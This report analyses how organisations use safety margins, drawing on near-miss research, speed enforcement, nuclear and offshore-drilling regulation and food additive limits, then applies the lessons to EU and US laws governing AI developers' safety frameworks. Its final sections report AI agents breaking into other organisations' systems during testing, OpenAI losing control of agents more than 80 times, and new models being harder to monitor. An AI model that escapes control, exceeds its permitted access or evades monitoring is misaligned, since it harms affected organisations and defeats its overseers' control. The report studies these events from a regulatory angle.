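The reassuring effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated the danger and took more risk afterwards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The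 pattern held for groups with different levels of expertise.

In an article on PreventionWeb, researchers give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. They call this a resilient near miss if the owner concludes that the house is safe there, and a vulnerable near miss if the owner concludes that only the trees saved it.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, others about one with obvious bad consequences, and a third group about neither. The people who heard about the harmless hurricane were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Their general appetite for risk hadn't changed, but they had become more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices.

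This comparison suggests a cautious reading of the "opposite effect". Visible damage kept people from relaxing, but it may not have made them more careful than people who had heard of no near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. That claim is too strong, because the result depends heavily on what people are told.

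An organisation can influence this interpretation. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) gave MBA students and NASA managers and contractors subtle messages about accountability, the importance of the project or avoiding risk. Across three studies, the messages made people examine near misses more critically. Such messages probably work better in a short exercise than in a company where staff also hear about the launch date every day.

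*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* also provides some evidence from real missions, using a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA flights. The database covers two decades, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). NASA staff reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety more and when more was at stake in a project. The reports alone can't show whether staff had become better at recognising near misses or whether more near misses had occurred. Laboratory experiments by the same researchers support the first explanation, because a stronger emphasis on safety also helped participants tell near misses from successes.

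The evidence from airlines is more encouraging. Georgetown University reports that two of the near-miss researchers and Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University, studied how airlines learn from incidents. According to Newswise, they thought airlines were collecting data successfully and should continue, but worried that airlines might overlook near misses that look benign. They advised airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because they are so common. Their advice is close to Vaughan's diagnosis of NASA, but it concerns an industry that was doing fairly well.

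### Drivers and the margin above the speed limit

Police usually allow some tolerance above the posted speed limit, partly because speed measurements aren't exact. A driver who knows this can treat the tolerance as permission to go faster, much as a company can treat a safety margin as room for a more capable model.

*Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety* (Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, 2012) evaluates a Finnish trial on a two-lane rural road with fixed cameras. The authorities lowered the enforcement tolerance from 20 km/h over the speed limit to 4 km/h and told the public. The researchers compared speeds before and after the change with speeds on a control road.

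Mean speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of vehicles exceeding the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2010) reports that this share halved, which implies a fall from about 24% to 12%. Speeds also became more uniform.

Some drivers had evidently been using the tolerance, but about three-quarters of vehicles had kept to the posted limit even when drivers could exceed it by almost 20 km/h without a fine. Cutting the tolerance by 16 km/h lowered the mean speed by less than a sixth of that amount. So the trial supports the claim that a tolerated excess changes behaviour, but not the stronger claim that everyone comes to treat the tolerated limit as the real one.

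ETSC reports that speeds fell by 3.3 to 3.6 km/h over a 6.5 km section, more than at the camera itself, so drivers were not just braking for the camera. The authorities did not process more offences than before, even though a much smaller excess now counted. Drivers may have slowed down enough to offset the stricter rule, but a cap on how many cases officials could handle would have the same result.

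The trial covered only one rural road, so it gives little support to a general theory of tolerances. The authorities changed the threshold and publicised the change at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the lower speeds, and the researchers inferred the safety benefit from those speeds. Finland lowered the threshold of its automatic enforcement in 2009, but ITS International says only that this has "probably" reduced speeds further.

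### Rasmussen's model of drift

In a 1997 theory, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both tend to push the organisation toward the point where accidents begin. Safety rules and training counter this pressure, and are usually meant to stop people some distance, called the margin, before that point.

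The pressures are unequal because people notice costs and workload every day, whereas they may learn where the accident boundary is only by crossing it. Several layers of protection make this worse, since weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose an AI company cuts the time for safety testing by a tenth before each release. After seven releases it has cut the time by more than half, although nobody proposed a cut that large.

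The near-miss experiments support the idea that a safe outcome can weaken people's resistance to risk, and the Finnish trial fits the idea that pressure in the other direction can restore some of the margin. Neither tested the central claim that costs and workload cause an organisation to drift over several years. The Finnish trial compared drivers' speeds before and after one change, so it can't show how drivers came to use the tolerance.

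*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 33 studies that found related dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is broad, but it was qualitative, and researchers who look for drift will often study organisations where they suspect it. The model also has no units, so nobody can measure how far an organisation is from the third boundary before an accident, and almost any history fits the model afterwards. For now, it describes the pressures on a company better than it predicts when they will cause an accident.

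### What is missing inside AI companies

No published study appears to have measured how staff at an AI company judge a model that exceeded a safety threshold and then caused no visible harm. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition, reassurance from earlier releases, poor internal communication and weak outside oversight make drift more likely in AI companies. But they call their contribution conceptual and accept that the public record is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions.

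One proposed way to tell whether companies are learning or coming to treat deviance as normal is to study successive versions of their safety frameworks. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive.

In this test, the timing of a change to a threshold is more informative than its direction, because a company may loosen a threshold after learning that it was too strict. Anthropic said it had learned this when it stopped requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves. Even the timing will be hard to interpret, because a rival's major release often both increases competitive pressure and provides new information about what models can do.

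For more direct evidence, researchers could run an experiment that gives staff at several companies the same invented test results but tells only half of them that an earlier model with similar scores had caused no known harm. If that half recommended release more often, the researchers could ask whether those staff had lowered their estimate of the risk or only felt safer. Companies could build on existing practice, since *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's framework mentions surveying employees about expected capability gains.

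### How far a release committee resembles a driver or a NASA engineer

Because the researchers control who receives information about a near miss, the experiments can show that this information changes decisions, but not how much it would change the decision of a committee that meets for weeks, reads test reports and can ask for more evidence. NASA's anomaly reports come from real work, but periods with a strong emphasis on safety may have differed from other periods in ways that also affected reporting.

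NASA staff are still a fairly good comparison for a release committee. They are technical experts in an organisation with deadlines and rare but terrible failures, and in the first study they treated near misses much as students did. A release committee has the advantage that it can write down its threshold before seeing the results. Barkett and colleagues also point out that people in AI safety are more aware of these dangers than NASA was at a comparable stage. But participants who rated a fictional manager had nothing to lose by criticising him, while committee members judge their own earlier decisions, work for a company that earns money from the release, and may never find out that a release was a near miss.

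Drivers resemble the committee less, because a driver decides alone, many times a day, and risks a modest fine. More importantly, the Finnish authorities chose the tolerance, measured the speeds and sent the fines. An AI developer mostly sets, measures and enforces its own threshold, so the trial is better evidence of what might happen if someone else enforced it.

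## How regulated industries let operators use margin

In some industries, operators legally and routinely use part of a safety margin because a regulator has decided beforehand how much they may use and under what conditions. The rules for American nuclear power are particularly detailed.

### Limits inside limits at a nuclear plant

Every American nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications that set its operating limits. The NRC explains that these limits come from the plant's safety analysis. If the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the licence sets that as the limit. An operator can't raise it during operation by arguing that the equipment would probably hold.

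The federal rule behind these documents, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, defines several kinds of limit, including safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, the safety limit for steam pressure in the reactor vessel is 1,325 pounds per square inch. If the pressure exceeds that limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause. The operator can't restart the reactor without formal NRC authorisation (see also Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). These requirements apply even if the plant's engineers are confident that the vessel could withstand 1,330.

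Protective equipment shuts down the reactor automatically at a lower point, called the trip setting. The operator has to choose this setting so that the equipment acts before the reactor reaches the safety limit. Peach Bottom's reactors trip at 1,085 pounds per square inch or below, which leaves at least 240 pounds per square inch for the pressure to rise while the shutdown takes effect.

Even the trip setting has an allowance for instrument drift. At the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, the reactor trips when neutron readings show 108% of full power, and the licence allows a setting of up to 109.5%, according to the NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1* (2012). If a check finds that the setting has moved outside a predefined tolerance, staff must confirm that the instrument works properly before returning it to service.

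A third kind of limit, the limiting condition for operation, sets the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run safely. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow, usually within a fixed time. Peach Bottom has duplicate instruments that stop the feedwater pumps and the turbine if the water in the reactor rises too high. If one channel fails, the operator has 72 hours to deal with it, or two hours if so many fail that the protection no longer works. An operator that misses either deadline generally has four more hours to cut the reactor's power below 22.6%.

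During those 72 hours, the operator is using margin with the regulator's permission. The NRC wrote the standard limiting conditions so that a safety system would still work after any single failure, and a plant with one channel out may no longer have that protection. The deadline keeps the added risk small. If the plant needs this equipment once every ten years on average, the chance of needing it in a given 72 hours is about 1 in 1,200. If the operator left the fault for a year, the chance would be about 1 in 10.

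### More power from a better meter

Nuclear operators can also use margin permanently. Since 1974, federal rules have required them to show that the emergency cooling system could cope if a broken pipe drained water from the reactor. For most plants, the calculation had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. The extra 2% was included in case the reactor was producing more heat than its instruments showed.

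Operators calculate a reactor's power from the heat the water carries away, so the result depends heavily on how accurately they measure the flow of feedwater, the water they pump in to make steam. The original meters usually measured a pressure difference across a narrow section of pipe, and deposits in the pipe could distort the reading. Newer meters send ultrasonic pulses through the water in both directions and calculate its speed from how much faster the pulses travel with the flow than against it.

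In 2000, the NRC let operators assume less than 102%, though never less than 100%, if they could show that their measurement error was smaller than 2% (NRC, 2000). An operator with a better meter still had to apply for a licence change before running its plant at higher power.

In February 2017, Exelon, which ran Peach Bottom, applied to produce an extra 65 megawatts of heat per reactor (Exelon Generation, *Request for License Amendment Regarding Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate*). The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2017) records the approval that November. The last row of the table multiplies the licensed power by the allowance for error.

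| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed power (megawatts of heat) | 3,951 | 4,016 |
| Allowance for measurement error | 2% | 0.34% |
| Highest power that the accident analysis has to cover | 4,030 | 4,030 |

The plant now runs closer to the power assumed in the accident analysis, but the highest power at which it might actually be running hasn't changed. Exelon reduced its measurement error, then used margin that had covered that error. This is a real example of the case in the theory section where better testing lets a company accept a higher score with the same chance of harm.

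The permission also depends on the meter working. If one of its measuring paths fails, the error rises to 0.5%, and Exelon has 72 hours to repair it or reduce power to 4,010 megawatts. If a meter fails completely, the plant has to return to 3,951 megawatts within the same time. Until then, staff use the old flow instruments, which they calibrate to the ultrasonic meter's last valid readings. Exelon argued that any fouling of those instruments would make them overstate the power, so the reactor would run slightly below the displayed figure.

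Peach Bottom had already used this meter to justify an increase of 1.62% in 2002. Exelon restored the margin before using it again in 2017, because the analyses for a 12.4% increase that the NRC approved in 2014 went back to assuming a 2% error. Someone who knew only about the 2002 and 2017 approvals could easily have accused the company of counting the same margin twice.

### Finding out what the margin was for

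Before the NRC let operators reduce the 2% margin, it had to investigate why the margin existed. Under the 1974 rule, the margin allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it covered other uncertainties too. The NRC searched the records of the original hearings but found no explanation for the choice of 2%. An earlier draft of the rule had mentioned only instrumentation error, and the NRC couldn't tell when or why the wording had changed.

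The regulator concluded that the margin had covered only errors in measuring power. It had asked the public whether there were other uncertainties to consider, and nobody who replied identified any. That is weak support for its conclusion, because the replies came from four utilities, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute and the maker of the ultrasonic meter, all of which supported the change.

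The NRC's better argument was that the effect was small. Experiments since 1974 suggested that other cautious assumptions in the method overstated the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in power altered the predicted temperature by only about 15°F, so Peach Bottom's increase would raise it by about 25°F. Even if the original 2% had been partly meant for something else, losing it would have mattered little by comparison.

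But the NRC didn't let operators use the same argument. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that a plant whose measurement error turned out to exceed 2% could offset the excess against the method's other cautious assumptions. The NRC refused to let plants apply the method in this "piecemeal" way. An operator that wanted credit for those assumptions could redo the whole analysis with realistic figures and account for all the uncertainties. Otherwise, it could reduce power while it fixed the problem.

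There is some tension here, since the NRC itself had cited those assumptions to justify the smaller margin. But it did so once, in public and for the whole industry. If operators could each do the same whenever a measurement came out badly, they could easily count the same margin twice, and a reviewer would struggle to track how much remained.

The NRC also rejected the institute's claim that more accurate measurement would make these plants safer overall. It said that the power increases might reduce the overall margin of safety, probably only slightly, and that this could be acceptable if the change was small and controlled. AI developers could be similarly candid by saying that they have given up a little safety and explaining why, instead of claiming that nothing has changed.

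### The half-pound margin in offshore drilling

After the Macondo blowout, American rules set a default margin for offshore drilling of 0.5 pounds per gallon of mud. In a well 18,000 feet deep, that changes the pressure at the bottom by about 470 pounds per square inch. The 2016 rule allowed a smaller margin if the operator justified it to the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

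According to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), operators objected to what they called strict enforcement of the half-pound margin, one of several requirements they said imposed undue burdens without significantly improving safety. They had a point about fixed numbers, because rock varies from well to well, and half a pound may be more than one well needs and too little for another.

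When BSEE revised the rule, it asked whether it should keep specifying a margin at all, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. It kept both the default margin and the requirement to justify anything less. IADC's *BSEE Well Control Final Rule Published* (2019) notes that the revised rule lets operators submit their justification before they apply for a drilling permit. JPT reports that it also lets an operator file a single plan for several wells.

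In WorkBoat's *BSEE issues revised well control rule*, environmental groups say the revision was "gutting" the safety improvements, while the head of an industry association says the original rule had technical flaws that made drilling less safe. The Interior Department, BSEE's parent body, also defended the revision in *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019), saying it removed unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. In *Well Control Rule Enhances Safe Offshore Operations* (2019), the American Petroleum Institute welcomed a standard that let BSEE approve margins case by case, using data and analysis, although operators could already ask for exceptions under the 2016 rule.

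"Gutting" is too strong a word for what the revision did to the drilling margin. The revision kept the number, and a BSEE (2019) fact sheet lists the margin requirements among the provisions that were not removed. Plans that cover several wells are a more reasonable worry. If an operator has misjudged the strength of the rock, the mistake could affect every well in the plan, and BSEE has fewer chances to notice it. But wells in the same field share much of their geology, so reviewing them together carefully may be better than reviewing each one in a hurry.

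The exception for exploration wells is harder to defend. According to JPT, an operator may be unable to guarantee half a pound there because its estimates of underground pressure are too uncertain. Unlike Exelon, which got a smaller margin after learning more about its reactor, these operators ask for one because they know too little to promise the usual margin. A smaller margin can still be reasonable if the operator's plan compensates for it, for example by measuring the pressure more often and stopping early if the readings look wrong. BSEE then has to judge whether those precautions are as good as the margin they replace, which is much harder than checking a number.

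### When it matters that someone eats too much of an additive

Food regulators face a slightly different problem, because consumers exceed limits without seeking permission. The main limit is the acceptable daily intake, which RIVM's *Glossary* defines as an estimate of how much of a substance people can consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk to their health.

Regulators usually set the acceptable daily intake with the hundredfold factor described in the theory section. If rats show no ill effects at 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the acceptable intake for people is 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 350 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

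The factor can change with the evidence. If regulators have good human data, they usually divide by 10 instead of 100, because they no longer have to guess how people compare with rats. As with the better flow meter, the margin shrinks because the uncertainty it covered is gone.

EUFIC, a European food information organisation, says in *What Is an Acceptable Daily Intake (ADI)?* that exceeding the limit on a given day is no cause for concern, because the limit has a large safety factor built in. This is a simple margin argument, and for a single day it's usually right. The stronger reason is that the limit is set for daily consumption over a lifetime. Someone who normally consumes half the acceptable intake, but has three times the limit on one day each month, still averages about 58% of it.

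The argument doesn't work for a substance that can do harm in one dose. Guidance from the International Programme on Chemical Safety uses a separate limit, called an acute reference dose, for short exposures.

It also works less well when people exceed the limit regularly. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recently suggested a lower acceptable intake for the pesticide acetamiprid, after new evidence raised doubts about its toxicity. Food Safety Magazine's *Acceptable Daily Intake (ADI)* reports that EFSA also recommended lowering the amounts allowed on crops, because existing levels posed a risk to consumers' health. EFSA didn't rely on the safety factor to cover the difference. Releasing an AI model is more like permitting a residue on crops than like exceeding the intake limit for one day, since the model usually stays available for months.

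EFSA also loosens limits when the evidence supports it. In 2025 it raised the acceptable daily intake of the sweetener acesulfame K from 9 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Reevaluates Safety of Artificial Sweetener Acesulfame K, Raises Acceptable Daily Intake* (2025). EFSA used the spare margin openly, by re-evaluating the sweetener, publishing its conclusions and changing the limit for everyone.

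### What approved uses of margin have in common

The table compares four ways of using margin with official approval.

| | Is the margin written down? | Who approves its use? | Is there a time limit? | What evidence is on file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with a failed instrument | Yes, as equipment that has to work | The NRC, in advance | Yes, often hours or days | The plant's safety analysis |
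| Raising a reactor's power | Yes, 2% | The NRC, for each plant | Only if the meter fails | The operator's application and the NRC's evaluation |
| Drilling with a smaller margin | Yes, 0.5 pounds per gallon | BSEE | No fixed number of days, but the approval covers particular wells | The operator's justification |
| Raising an acceptable daily intake | Yes, usually a factor of 100 | A food safety authority | No, but the authority can revise it | Toxicology studies and the authority's assessment |

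In each of these cases, the operator needs permission from somebody who won't profit from the decision, even though the operator may do most of the analysis and usually knows the equipment better than the regulator does. In the AI releases described earlier, the company that wanted to release the model also decided whether enough margin remained.

The time limits vary more. A deadline makes sense when an instrument breaks, because the operator knows how to restore the missing protection, but it makes less sense when a sweetener turns out to be safer than people thought. Nuclear regulators handle a case between these two well by letting Peach Bottom run at higher power indefinitely, but only while they keep receiving the evidence that justified the increase.

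An operator can give a regulator its evidence without making all of it public. The NRC prepared two versions of its Peach Bottom evaluation and removed commercially sensitive information from the public one, but its own staff could read everything. An AI company that worries about revealing how to misuse its model could likewise share evidence with an outside reviewer.

### Whether regulators agree too easily

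A regulator's approval provides little protection if the regulator approves almost anything. The NRC's Inspector General criticised it for letting Davis-Besse postpone an inspection, and critics can also cite its record on power increases.

The 2000 rule began with an exemption for one operator, TXU Electric. The NRC expected others to ask for the same exemption and changed the rule partly to avoid a series of requests. This seems similar to the process Vaughan described at NASA, in which an exception becomes normal practice. The increases also add up. Peach Bottom's reactors started in the 1970s with a licensed power of 3,293 megawatts, and after four increases they are allowed 22% more.

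Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002), staff don't review an area in detail if the existing analysis already covers the proposed higher power level. Reviews typically took six to eight months, and the NRC said a good application could shorten this by two or three months.

Most of this has a reasonable explanation. The NRC did turn TXU's exemption into a general rule, but it published its reasons and still made each plant prove that its own measurements were accurate. Better meters account for only about 4 of the 22 percentage points of Peach Bottom's growth, and the rest needed other analyses. Reusing an old analysis is also sensible if it was sound and already covers the new conditions.

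The reviews appear to be thorough. The operator of Shearon Harris sent the NRC 15 supplementary letters, and approval took 13 months. For Peach Bottom, the NRC ran independent calculations to check selected parts of the analysis. Its staff also asked Exelon to explain why it now calculated an error of 0.34% for a meter that had been credited with slightly less accuracy in 2002. The calculated difference was 0.02 percentage points, worth less than one megawatt, and came mainly from a correction to how Exelon had handled the properties of steam.

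An approval can still rest on bad evidence. In January 2004 the NRC allowed the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to raise its power from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts, based on a different ultrasonic meter. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Westinghouse then told the operator the meter might not be accurate enough. The operator asked for its old limit back on 7 May, before it had used the extra power, and the NRC agreed a week later. The NRC could correct the mistake quickly only because Westinghouse reported the problem and the operator acted on it. At Davis-Besse, employees instead gave the NRC false information.

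## Laws and company procedures that constrain AI developers

Unlike nuclear operators, AI companies do not need a regulator's permission to use a safety margin. But a few laws now apply to their safety frameworks, and the companies have their own procedures for deciding whether to release a model. How much each law or procedure constrains a developer depends on who sets the threshold, who decides whether a model has crossed it, what the developer must do if it has, and the consequences of a breach.

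### The European Union's margin rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act describes these duties broadly. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure advanced models.

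Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The margin rule is in Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, a company must define measurable tiers that work much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

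When the company judges a particular model, it must apply its criteria "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties of":

- "systemic risk sources", for example a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
- "systemic risk assessments", for example weak elicitation, or similar assessments that turned out to be inaccurate;
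- "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations", for example safeguards that somebody gets around or switches off.

The last item addresses a form of double counting described in the theory section. A company that uses its whole margin to cover errors in testing also needs an allowance for failures in its filters.

Under the Code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The same duties apply if the company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

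### Whether a company could cite the margin to justify an excess

Suppose a company expects serious harm at a score of 80 and leaves a 20-point margin. Under the Code, it can accept the risk without further safeguards only up to a score of 60. If its model scores 63, it can't defend a release by saying that 17 points remain, because it has already said that the appropriate margin is 20.

The company can still release the model if it adds good enough safeguards, since reaching a tier isn't a breach. It could also argue that better tests have reduced its uncertainty, so 17 points are now enough. Exelon did something similar with its better flow meter, and the Code allows this. But the company would have to revise its framework, record how and why, and, within five business days, give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Unlike Exelon, it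 wouldn't need approval first.

The rule is weak because it sets no minimum for an "appropriate" margin. A company that describes its margin only in words can always say that some of it remains, which is hard to disprove. A Commission official trying to enforce the rule might first have to persuade the company to say what its margin was.

The Code makes that somewhat easier by requiring a company to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, with "details of the safety margins incorporated", and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must submit an interim report on time with its reasons for proceeding.

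Officials may know much more than the public about how companies use their margins. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary. Similarly, the NRC's staff could read the commercially sensitive parts of the Peach Bottom evaluation. This access helps only if the AI Office has enough people who can find the mistakes in the report.

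The Code also makes a narrow allowance for marginal risk. A company doesn't have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This avoids the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described, because a model that is even slightly more capable than the best downloadable one doesn't qualify.

The Code asks companies to separate roles internally. The simplest way to comply includes making a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for monitoring risk, and that person must not also run research or product development. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. The person who assesses the margin is therefore not responsible for the product, but still works for the company that wants to release it.

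### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. If it uses these facilities, companies will no longer be alone in deciding whether their models have crossed a threshold.

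A fine of 3% of annual sales is large enough to matter. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would pay $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of sales.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. These requests are formal demands for documents, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The article dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

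In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission later asked for more detail, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, which OpenAI has admitted is true of Astra.

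In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case could depend on how broadly the Act applies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes it as the first test of enforcement, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act has exemptions for research, and these break-ins happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Even if the Commission wins, the case may clarify little about margins, because it concerns how models behaved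 in tests, not whether a company released a model past a threshold.

The Commission may also lack the staff for detailed disputes about margins. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In November 2026, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

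### California's law and its price

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must explain in the framework how they set their thresholds, but the law doesn't set any thresholds itself or require a safety margin.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Only the state's attorney general can seek this penalty. As the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, the law also protects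 whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management able to notice a breach.

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. According to another California Legislature analysis, the legislature also exempted companies' good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. Companies only have to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use internally.

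A $1 million fine is unlikely by itself to deter a leading AI company, since a company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in that much in under eleven minutes. A proven violation would also damage the company's reputation and might help other people sue it, which could cost far more than the fine. If Vaughan is right about managers who sincerely believe they are complying, a larger fine would have little effect on them.

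SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to breach its own framework, so the law constrains a company less if its framework promises little. Suppose one company promises to stop at a score of 60 and another promises to take "appropriate measures" at high levels of ability. If both release a model that scores 63 without new safeguards, only the first, more careful company has clearly broken the law.

### What came of the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

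The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards was an early test of SB 53, which had taken effect about a month before the release. The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint. Investigations are often confidential, so this doesn't mean he rejected it. No public decision has settled whether OpenAI interpreted its framework correctly.

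The good-faith exemption might not have protected OpenAI. It covers statements, such as a company's honest but mistaken description of its compliance. The duty to follow the framework is separate, and the analyses describe no similar exemption for a company that honestly misread its own rules.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of causing the attack on Hugging Face as a result. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, which rely on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, not directly on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

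The older laws may be more useful to the state. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair competition law. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as separate violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works, which could constrain future releases in a way that a fine wouldn't.

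OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta alleges in the suit that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If courts accept this kind of argument, a voluntary framework could have legal consequences even where SB 53 doesn't apply to it. That would encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

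### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let a court consider whether a company's safety margin was big enough, as well as whether the company had kept its promises. The governor negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law.

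Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Audits could be very useful where a framework is specific. For example, an auditor of Anthropic's first policy could have asked for the calculation behind the 6x buffer and found that nobody had done that calculation in one area. Readers would not have had to wait for the company to disclose this.

An auditor can do much less with a vague framework. If a company promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor can check that the company held the right meetings and wrote the right reports, but has no agreed standard for deciding whether it reduced the risk enough. An annual audit could also easily come after the company has released a model and moved on to the next.

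### The separate compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to address these laws and kept their older policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the EU Code, in May 2026.

Critics object that companies' legal frameworks promise less than their voluntary policies. If a commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, a company can abandon it without violating SB 53, which requires the company to comply with its legal framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the two sides would then first argue about which document applies.

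OpenAI's explanation partly supports the critics, because OpenAI acknowledges that some of its safety practices "go beyond current legal requirements". That doesn't mean it plans to drop them. The company says that the Preparedness Framework, which includes these practices, remains the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties.

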